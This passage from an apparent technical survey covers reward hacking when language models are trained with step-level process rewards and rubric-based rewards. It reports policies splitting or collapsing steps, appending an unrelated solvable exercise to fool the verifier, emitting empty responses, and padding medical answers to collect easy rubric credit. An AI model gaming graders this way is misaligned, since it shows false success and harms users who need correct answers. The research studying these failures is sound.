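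Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected process supervision on a much larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a process reward model on the labels. Given many attempts at each problem from a fixed model, it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems. Its score for a solution was the product of the probabilities that each step is correct:

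$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{step } t \text{ is correct})$$

This estimates the chance that the whole solution is right, and adding a step can only lower it. But Lightman and colleagues used the score only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the model couldn't learn to exploit it. Researchers who later used step verdicts in reinforcement learning often averaged or summed them instead.

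### Splitting steps to raise the average

If the reward is the average of the step verdicts, with 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, a four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75. If the policy splits the three correct steps into nine smaller ones, the solution scores 0.9, though the mathematics is the same and the answer is still wrong. With w wrong steps out of n, the score is 1 − w/n, which approaches 1 as n grows and w stays fixed. The next table compares four ways of combining the verdicts.

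| Rule | 3 of 4 steps correct | 9 of 10 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Sum | 3 | 9 |
| Product | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |

A policy can pad a derivation just by splitting the lines it already has, whereas padding a biography requires writing additional true statements.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw a policy do this in *ScalePRM*. They trained reward models, without human labels or known answers, to judge every step of a solution and then give a final verdict on the whole. Their best reward model also wrote out its reasoning before each judgment. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems, with GRPO and groups of 16 solutions. One of their rewards was

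$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where y is 1 if the final verdict is "correct" and 0 otherwise. Solutions in an invalid format earned 0.

The number of steps rose with the reward. Early in training, the policy solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps. Later it took 39, adding steps such as a remark that a symbol in the question represents a number. Both solutions reached the right answer, 70, although the longer one wrongly listed 14 among the divisors of 56 above 16 before discarding it. When a solution passes the final verdict, extra steps raise the reward only by reducing the share of steps that the verifier rejects, rightly or wrongly.

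Extra steps raise the reward only slightly. If the verifier rejects one step, the reward is 0.979 with 19 steps and 0.990 with 39. But GRPO's normalisation can still turn this difference into a large advantage if the other solutions in the group all score the same. Once a policy solves a problem reliably, it may have only small differences like this left to learn from.

### Collapsing into one step, and adding a second problem

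Another reward in the same experiments pushed the policy the other way. It gave each of a solution's K steps +1/K if correct and −1/K if wrong, then standardised these scores across all steps of all solutions in the group. The sum of the standardised scores from each step onward made up a fifth of that step's advantage.

Suppose a group contains two copies of the same correct solution, one divided into ten steps and the other written as one. The ten steps score 0.1 each and the single step scores 1. Across all eleven steps, the mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the normalized score is +3.16 for the single step and −0.32 for each of the ten. The first of the ten steps is credited with the sum of all ten scores, −3.16. Training therefore favours the undivided copy. Rahman and colleagues found that the policy ended up putting entire solutions inside one step marker. The reward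 model usually approved the first part of the block, which was enough for a positive score.

The final verdict alone is a whole-output reward, and the policy hacked that too. After a failed attempt, it added an unrelated exercise that it could solve, and the reward model judged the exercise instead. In one case the policy answered 2.5 to a problem about a walk, where the correct answer was 204 minutes. It then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and earned the full reward. With the two reward models that judged every step, training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to near zero. With a reward model that gave only a final verdict, training also collapsed, but not until about training step 400.

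The researchers stopped this hack with format rules that allow one answer block, one boxed result and nothing after the answer. The table gives the average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. The hacks in the last two rows appeared when there was no penalty on the number of steps.

| Reward | Hack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the known answer | none reported | 38.0 |
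| Final verdict only | added problem, before the format rules | 41.1 |
| Share of correct steps (40%) and final verdict (60%) | more and smaller steps | lowest of the four reward-model designs |
| Verdict combined with standardised step scores | one-step solutions | 41.2 |
| Verdict applied only to steps that agree with it | more and smaller steps | 44.0 |

The design in the last row doesn't change the size of the reward. If a solution fails, training discourages only the steps marked wrong, and if it succeeds, training encourages only the steps marked correct. This design scores about three points higher than training on the final verdict alone. Two of the three test sets have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem on either moves the average by about one point.

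In a broader comparison on six benchmarks, a policy trained on the verifier's final verdict averaged 47.4%, against 43.9% for one trained on known answers, and scored higher on all six. A policy trained with a reward model that judged the steps without writing out its reasoning averaged 44.1%, barely better than checking answers. Checking steps helped here, but mostly by giving the verifier more information on which to base its single verdict.

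### Adding up step rewards

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found another way for step rewards to go wrong in *Stop Summation*. In standard reinforcement learning, the credit for an action is the sum of the rewards from that point on. If step i earns rᵢ, the credit for step t, leaving aside any discount for later rewards, is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i$$

Their process reward model gave positive scores to good steps and negative scores to bad ones. In one of their training examples, the task is to rotate a complex number. The policy planned the solution in three steps, carried it out in six more and got the wrong answer. The next table shows the credit for each step under the sum of step rewards and under their proposed alternative, which uses the lowest step reward.

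| Step | Content | Step reward | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plan | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | plan | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | plan | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

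With the summed reward, training makes the planning steps of this failed solution more likely and the solving steps less likely. If the policy had stopped after the plan, it would have earned 2.71 in total instead of 2.54. Policies trained this way learned to write plans without carrying them out. One response to a trigonometry problem listed seven steps, each naming an identity to apply, and never calculated a value.

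The minimum-based credit treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. If the worst step is step w, then

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares the blame, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get nothing. In practice, Cheng and colleagues kept the summing code and changed the rewards that go into it:

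$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction gives the most weight to the lowest rewards. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the transformed rewards in the example add up to −0.66, close to the true minimum of −0.70.

With the sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average over five benchmarks had dropped to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With the minimum, training was stable for over 200 steps. The next table gives the best average each model reached. In the combined version, the model was also rewarded for matching the known answer on a tenth of the problems.

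| Model | Untrained | Known answers only | Step rewards, minimum | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The score of 53.3 depends heavily on one small test, AMC 2023, where the combined version scored 82.5 and the other two scored 60. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions of that model are within a point of each other. For the other two models, the combined version still leads by about 2.5 to 3.5 points when AMC 2023 is excluded.

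These scores also come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they don't show what happened later. In the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step rewards alone, reward hacking began at training step 270. The reward from the process model kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Such runs ended with responses like "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scores each step from the text before it, so its scores couldn't reflect that no solution would follow.

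Using the minimum step score as the reward encourages empty responses for the same reason that a whole-output reward favours short biographies. Another step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest response is a single harmless step. Summing the step scores instead encourages more of whatever scores well. Known answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to prevent the empty responses, because a response without a solution can't match a known answer.

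Cheng and colleagues also got one-step solutions. They had compared each response with the average step reward of the others in its group, which penalised responses with more steps, so the policy stopped using the blank lines that separated its steps. Computing the comparison per token fixed the problem.

Adding known answers didn't make training safe in every setting. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step rewards, training collapsed at step 365, a few updates after the answer checker began accepting long, repetitive responses. Scoring these responses 0 didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition test missed.

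### A step bonus that cancels out

There is a kind of step reward that a policy can't inflate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, long before anyone trained language models this way. They asked when designers can add a guiding reward F to the original reward R without changing which policy is best. Their answer uses a *potential* Φ, a number attached to each state, and pays the agent for the change in it:

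$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one and γ is the discount on future rewards. The theorem states that R + F and R have the same optimal policies. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential-based rewards are the only additions that guarantee this whatever the rules of the environment.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, describes an agent that researchers trained to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent earned a reward for riding toward the goal and received no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. If the reward is based on a potential, riding back subtracts exactly the reward that riding out added.

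A solution never loops, since the text only gets longer. The cancellation has to come at the end. Let s₀ be the prompt and sₜ the prompt plus the first t steps. Without a discount (γ = 1), the rewards for n steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Finishing the response leads to a final state with a potential of 0, which subtracts Φ(sₙ). What remains is −Φ(s₀), and this is the same for every response to the prompt, whether it has four steps or forty.

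*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using the share of valid steps as the potential. Take the two versions of the wrong solution again, with the error in the last step and Φ(s₀) = 0.

| Version | Rewards for the steps | Subtotal | Taken back at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | +1, 0, 0, −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 10 steps | +1, eight times 0, −0.10 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |

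Splitting the steps raises the subtotal but not the total. The guide presents process reward models as a direct application of the theorem, but this holds only if training subtracts the potential at the end. The 0.4 k/n term in the reward that Rahman and colleagues tested is the subtotal without that subtraction, and their policy inflated it. A fixed bonus b for every correct step fails in the same way because its total, kb, differs between responses, while a potential-based reward must give every response the same total.

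If the shaping rewards always add up to the same total, they make no difference when each response receives a single number, as it usually does in GRPO. They do matter when training credits steps separately, because the credit for step t + 1 is then the final reward minus Φ(sₜ). If the potential estimates the chance of success and drops from 0.6 to 0.1 at a bad step, that step gets an immediate reward of −0.5, so training can discourage that step specifically.

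The theorem doesn't rule out reward hacking, because shaping keeps the best policy for the original reward even if that reward is flawed. If an answer with an added matrix exercise passes the final check, adding the exercise is still optimal after shaping. A badly wrong potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change the optimum. The minimum-based credit that Cheng and colleagues used isn't a difference of potentials, so it has no such guarantee.

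### Experiments from 2026

Policies have also learned hacks that don't involve changing the formatting. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave small models +1 for each sentence of reasoning that agreed with a source document and −1 for each that didn't. The models began to write sentences that were faithful to the document but contributed nothing to the answer. To counter this, the paper penalized sentences that added no information. Penalizing sentences just for being similar would have worked badly on long reasoning, because useful steps often resemble earlier ones.

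Capping step credit may limit reward hacking. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an audit of a reward that gives 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, right or wrong. The trained policy wrote about six lines on average. Its correct solutions had more lines than its wrong ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic. The audit found no sign of simple padding. But a fourth line adds no reward, so the reward gave little incentive to pad, and the paper doesn't rule out subtler hacks.

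*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses step scores to rank the wrong solutions without rewarding them as a group. In one example, the policy had to maximise a fraction with four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, when the maximum is about 0.81. The argument was tidy, and its step scores combined to 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average for the wrong solutions in the group, left a bonus of 0.093. Correct solutions kept their full scores.

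This subtraction applies only to wrong solutions, so it widens the gap between right and wrong answers and acts as an extra whole-output reward. The paper describes it as a way to reduce noise without changing the expected update, which would be true if it applied to every solution in the group. The subtraction also gives no protection in a group with no correct solutions, where the step scores are the only signal and training reinforces the wrong solution that scores highest.

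On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way with eight solutions per problem scored 74.9%. The version trained only on answers, with sixteen solutions per problem, scored 69.7%. Both scores are averages over ten runs, so they are more reliable than most in this area. However, the solutions averaged only 12 to 18 steps.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the process reward model only to find the first error in a solution. Of 3,000 wrong solutions from training, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. The researchers also took 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics exam and had a model continue from the correct openings of its failed attempts. On eight of the problems, the model had failed all 32 attempts from scratch but found a correct solution from at least one of these openings.

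This method gives a correct solution a reward of 1. A wrong solution gets a smaller reward, α, placed at the end of the correct steps before its first error or at an earlier point within them. Tokens up to that point get α and later tokens get 0, and training then subtracts the group's average. The credit is α whether three correct steps or nine come before the error, so splitting steps into smaller ones doesn't increase it.

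The benefit of crediting correct steps should grow with the length of the solution. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, learning from whole-output rewards takes at least on the order of 2ᴴ/H samples for solutions of H steps, while learning with credit for correct opening steps takes on the order of H. For 20 steps, 2ᴴ/H is about 52,000. They report that the method beat both whole-output rewards and earlier uses of process reward models on several mathematics benchmarks.

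A policy can still earn α without making progress, because a wrong solution needs only one correct opening step, and restating the problem might count as one. The damage should be smaller than with an average over steps, since a longer correct opening earns no more and steps after the first error get no credit. But if the reward model misses the first error, it can credit the mistake as part of the correct opening.

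## Checklists: criteria summed, or required together

Medical advice, essays and explanations of research usually have no known answer or set of tests to check against. To train a model on such tasks, developers often write a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for one prompt, and have a language model judge each response against it. The criteria are then the units. Because the developers fix the list in advance, a policy can't add easy units as it can in a biography, or split units as it can in a derivation. It can still meet the easy criteria and skip the hard ones, and a criterion such as "explains the risks" leaves more room for grading errors than a software test does.

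Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of computing such a reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In the most common one, the judge gives each criterion i a score sᵢ of 1 or 0. Each criterion has a weight wᵢ, which is negative if the criterion names something to avoid. The reward is a weighted sum, clipped so that it stays between 0 and 1:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

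Additive aggregation adds up the weights of the criteria a response meets, so one criterion can make up for another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a real rubric for a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing concrete warning signs that call for urgent care is worth 10. Repeating the user's statement that the pain came after a car accident is worth 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury is worth 7. A response that does only these last two things scores 15/233, while one that gives only the warning signs scores 10/233.

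The criteria also differ in difficulty. Before training, a model can already remind people to drink water, but it can't reliably identify who needs an ambulance. If both criteria are worth the same, training raises the reward fastest by making the reminder more common.

### A stronger judge with the same rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated judge errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

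Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured what share of their weight all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316.

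Across the four runs, the training judges gave 53,447 of these wrong credits. In 36.0% of them, the response supplied only some of the things the criterion asked for, such as two of three symptoms. In another 34.6%, the judge credited the response with stating something it had not, such as the required reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors.

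The grading instructions had told the judges to credit a criterion only if the output met every part of it. A developer can require several things together by writing them into one criterion, but the judge may give full credit when the output meets only half of them.

Better judging left a second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the stronger judge and compared its responses with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric in front of them, the frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

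| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults. The trained policy improved most on the content that was easiest to add. The share of criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4% for safety disclaimers, but only from 21.1% to 33.7% for specific facts. Its responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

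The size of this reversal depends partly on the frontier models' instructions, which listed conciseness and relevance as separate qualities and warned against long lists with errors. The models may therefore penalize long answers more than some users would. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 here. Each configuration also had only one training run.

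Mahmoud and colleagues blame the rubrics, which leave important failures unmentioned. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same reversal and blames the sum.

### Groups that must hold

The paper's alternative, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training begins. Each group covers one phase of the task, such as recognising an emergency or planning the tests. Let qᵢ be 1 if the response complies with criterion i, which for a negative criterion means avoiding what it names. The reward is then

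$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k S_k}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad S_k = \prod_{i \in C_k} q_i, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in C_k} |w_i|$$

where Cₖ is the set of criteria in group k, Sₖ is 1 only if the response complies with all of them, and Wₖ is their combined weight. This is conjunctive aggregation within groups and additive aggregation between them. Each group works like a small whole-output reward, so the gain from meeting one criterion depends on how likely the rest of its group is to hold.

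For the car accident, ProRubric divides the 32 criteria into four groups. Recognising the emergency has a weight of 59, explaining the possible causes 118, describing the expected tests 36 and communicating clearly 20. Suppose the warning signs criterion belongs to the emergency group, and a response meets every criterion except that one. Under the plain sum, the response scores 223/233, or 0.96. With groups, it loses all 59 points for the emergency group and scores 0.75.

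The product depends only on what the criteria mention. A response can meet all of them and still bury the advice to go to hospital under pages of other material. ProRubric therefore ends each group's description with a *failure clause*, a condition under which the group earns nothing, whatever else the response contains. The emergency group fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent. If the criteria were summed, a policy could offset a deduction for this by adding something else.

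The product in the formula is an idealisation. In practice, a language model rewrites each group of criteria as a short paragraph, and the judge returns one verdict on the whole paragraph, so no individual scores are multiplied. The method therefore relies on the judge to enforce requirements with several parts, which Mahmoud and colleagues found judges credit too easily.

### Editing answers before any training

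The researchers checked what each reward would encourage by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recording how the reward changed. The table gives the changes in points out of 100. The reward in the middle column uses the original criteria word for word and adds an instruction that all criteria in a group must hold.

| Edit to the answer | Summed | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
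|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, same meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing a response changes its reward by about one point, so smaller differences mean little. When the criteria are summed, omitting the most important advice barely lowers the reward, and naming one more item raises it by several times that amount. Grouping the criteria removes the reward for naming things. The failure clauses substantially lower the reward for including the needless test, while grouping alone barely lowers it.

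Two results are less favorable to the method. Partly meeting a criterion raises ProRubric's reward slightly more than it raises the summed reward. This suggests that the judge isn't applying the requirement strictly, since a strict conjunction should give little credit for partial success. Deleting the key advice lowers the reward by only 2.2 points even under ProRubric. This is likely in part because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the group containing that advice, so the deletion couldn't lower that group's score any further.

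### Training with the sum and without it

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with each reward for 300 steps of GRPO, with groups of eight responses and three random seeds per reward. They scored the trained models' responses on *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage is the HealthBench score under the detailed criteria for each prompt, which are similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used. These measure whether the response gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

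| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria summed | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Summed, with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
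| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with graded credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half, and the drop came early. In a repeat of the runs with regular checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps under the sum, but only to 50.3 under ProRubric. When a user writes only that their baby has a fever, the policy trained on the sum replies with 10,890 characters and fails both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric policy replies with 5,277 characters and meets both.

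Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42% but raised appropriateness by only about a point. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria and removing the weight of duplicates and formatting didn't help either. A weighted sum still gives credit for the other criteria.

Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. The grouping result is the best evidence that the way of combining criteria matters, because the wording of the criteria did not change.

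It is weaker evidence for requiring criteria together. Scoring each group from 0 to 3 instead of pass or fail did about as well as the strict version (36.3 against 36.8, with a spread between seeds of about two to three points). The reward in the sixth row used no groups. The judge read the original checklist and gave the whole response one score from 1 to 10, and this partial-credit reward reached 36.7. None of the versions that did better scored each criterion alone and added up the results. But an overall score isn't always safe. For factual text, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that rating the whole response led the policy toward styles that the verifier favoured.

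Merging all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group matched ProRubric on appropriateness but scored 1.5 points lower on coverage. In about two-thirds of its training groups, all eight rewards were identical, so the policy learned nothing from them. Using several criteria groups per response keeps more of the training signal.

None of these policies got back to the untrained model's 54.1. Adding a strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model brought ProRubric to 53.6, but its coverage was only 28.4, barely above where it started, so it had learned little. The policy trained on the summed reward reached 49.3 with the same penalty. ProRubric still sums the reward across groups, and its answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

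The researchers also trained the model by imitation, without reinforcement learning, on example responses from earlier work, which had used the rubrics to pick the best of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the model matched ProRubric's coverage. A larger version fell 12 points on a test of graduate-level science questions, but the medical result suggests that choosing the best of a few ordinary responses by rubric score does much less harm than training against that score for hundreds of steps.

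### How far the criteria are also to blame

One of the paper's experiments supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric: that the response should answer what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They gave it a large weight, equal to the average weight of a ProRubric group. With this criterion, the summed reward reached an appropriateness of 34.2, almost the same gain as from grouping. ProRubric with the same criterion reached 43.1. Among rewards without a drift penalty, only the single overall score with that criterion was higher, at 44.1.

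The researchers left the extra criterion out of their method because it overlaps heavily with the physicians' criteria. The training judge also applied it poorly. A stronger model reviewed a sample of the judge's "unmet" verdicts on this criterion and found about half of those on the untrained model's answers unwarranted. Still, the effects of the two repairs add up, so missing criteria and summing the criteria each seem to cause part of the fall.

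The evaluation also depends on language models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored appropriateness, and it agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). It also wrote ProRubric's group descriptions, but having a different model write them changed the result by less than two points, and word-for-word grouping involves no rewriting. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, gave the untrained model 33.7, the sum 14.4, ProRubric 20.3 and word-for-word grouping 22.4. These scores confirm the benefit of grouping in medicine but not an added benefit from the rewritten descriptions and failure clauses.

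### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers trained separate policies for three other subjects and scored responses to 200 prompts per subject against four general criteria, such as whether the response answers the main request first and avoids repetition. The table shows the change from the untrained model for two rewards. The last two columns show the change in the summed reward in the same kind of editing test as before.

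| Subject | Training on the sum | Training on ProRubric | Edit: name an item | Edit: add unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The results for dialogue were much like those for medicine, and grouping the criteria word for word was enough to undo the damage. In science, a typical criterion requires a derivation, so mentioning the right term earns nothing, but the policy could still raise its reward by adding correct, unrequested material. Word-for-word grouping and the single overall score each recovered at most 3.2 points in science, against 7.5 for ProRubric. The researchers think that long lists of demanding criteria overload the judge unless they are condensed first.

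The two judge models disagreed on whether the science answers got worse. When they compared answers without seeing a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the policy trained on the sum in nearly every decided pair, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of them. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges weighted these qualities differently.

On writing tasks, training on the summed criteria improved the responses. This would not have been expected from the editing test, where adding unrequested material raised the reward almost as much as in medicine. The researchers don't settle on a cause, but they suggest that writing policies may work the extra material into the text instead of appending it.

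Strict grouping can also be the wrong choice when users want everything listed. On ResearchQA, a test in which a good answer covers many findings from the literature, ProRubric scored 61.1, while summing the criteria scored 62.9. But ProRubric led by 1.3 points when averaged over seven tests in all subjects.

### Prerequisites between criteria

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed a more fine-grained fix in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, they observed that summing criteria gives credit for one criterion even when the response fails another that the first depends on. They represent these dependencies as a graph and use it to withhold that credit.

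Suppose a rubric gives one point each for identifying a bacterial infection, naming the right antibiotic and giving the right dose. A response that diagnoses a virus but gives the right antibiotic and dose scores 2/3 if the points are summed, and 0 if the last two criteria count only when the first is met. A response with the right diagnosis and antibiotic but the wrong dose scores 2/3 under either rule, but would score 0 if all three criteria were required together.

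A dependency graph can therefore enforce the order of the reasoning and still give credit for honest partial work. But somebody has to mark the dependencies for every prompt, a step ProRubric avoids.

### Credit for content that isn't there

Both the sum and the product assume that the judge's verdict on a criterion reflects whether the response meets it. Fan and Yoon (2026) tested this in *MetaRubric* with 1,000 training responses that the judge had credited on some criterion. They edited each response in two ways, once by removing everything that met the criterion and leaving general statements, and once by removing only general statements. The judges then graded the edited responses.

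| Judge | Kept the credit after losing the required content | Kept the credit after losing general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Fan and Yoon call such awards *vacuous credit*. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

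Requiring a group of criteria together reduces vacuous credit but doesn't remove it. Suppose a response meets none of the five criteria in a group, and the judge wrongly accepts each one 82% of the time, independently. The response earns on average 82% of the available credit under a sum and 37% under a product. With the better judge, which wrongly accepts each criterion 69.8% of the time, the product gives 17%. The product loses most of this advantage if the judge tends to make its errors on all five criteria at once.

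MetaRubric attacks the individual verdict instead. The judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present (coverage), and whether evidence backs it up (support). The criterion earns only the lowest of these scores:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

If the judge gives a criterion 0.9 for satisfaction but finds only 0.1 of the required content, the criterion earns 0.1. The reward is still a sum over the criteria, but it is capped if the response makes unsupported claims elsewhere, and it is multiplied by a factor between one-half and one for padding or irrelevance. The method also rewrites unclear criteria during training and shifts weight toward groups of criteria that the policy often fails.

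MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical abstracts, by 6.0 to 20.4 points across three models compared with standard GRPO on a fixed rubric. The largest gain came from a model on which standard GRPO had done poorly. MetaRubric beat the best of four other training methods on PubMedQA by 0.2 to 1.8 points. On HealthBench-Hard, the hardest part of HealthBench, it gained 2.5 to 3.2 points over standard GRPO. Removing the checks for coverage and support lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points, while freezing the wording and the weights lowered it by 3.2, so the checks account for less than half of the improvement. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once.

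### Hiding part of the checklist

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left a random part of it out of the reward each time. If mₖ is 1 for a criterion they keep and 0 for one they drop, the reward becomes

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The training judge grades all sixteen responses to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO still compares them fairly. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score from that judge, GPT-4o-mini, kept rising, while its score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked around step 240 and then declined. The next table gives the stronger judge's scores on two tests that differ from the training data.

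| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but barely changed the best score on HealthBench-Hard, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have done about as well without it. However, a developer can't tell from the training judge's score when that peak has come.

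Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a stronger judge. They sample answers with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric in the prompt. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without it. In each of their four runs, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' score peaked.

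The mathematics of dropout explains why it delays the problem without curing it. For a response i, let δₖ be its score on criterion k minus the average for its group. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response's advantage uᵢ is the sum of the terms wₖδₖ. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability f, then

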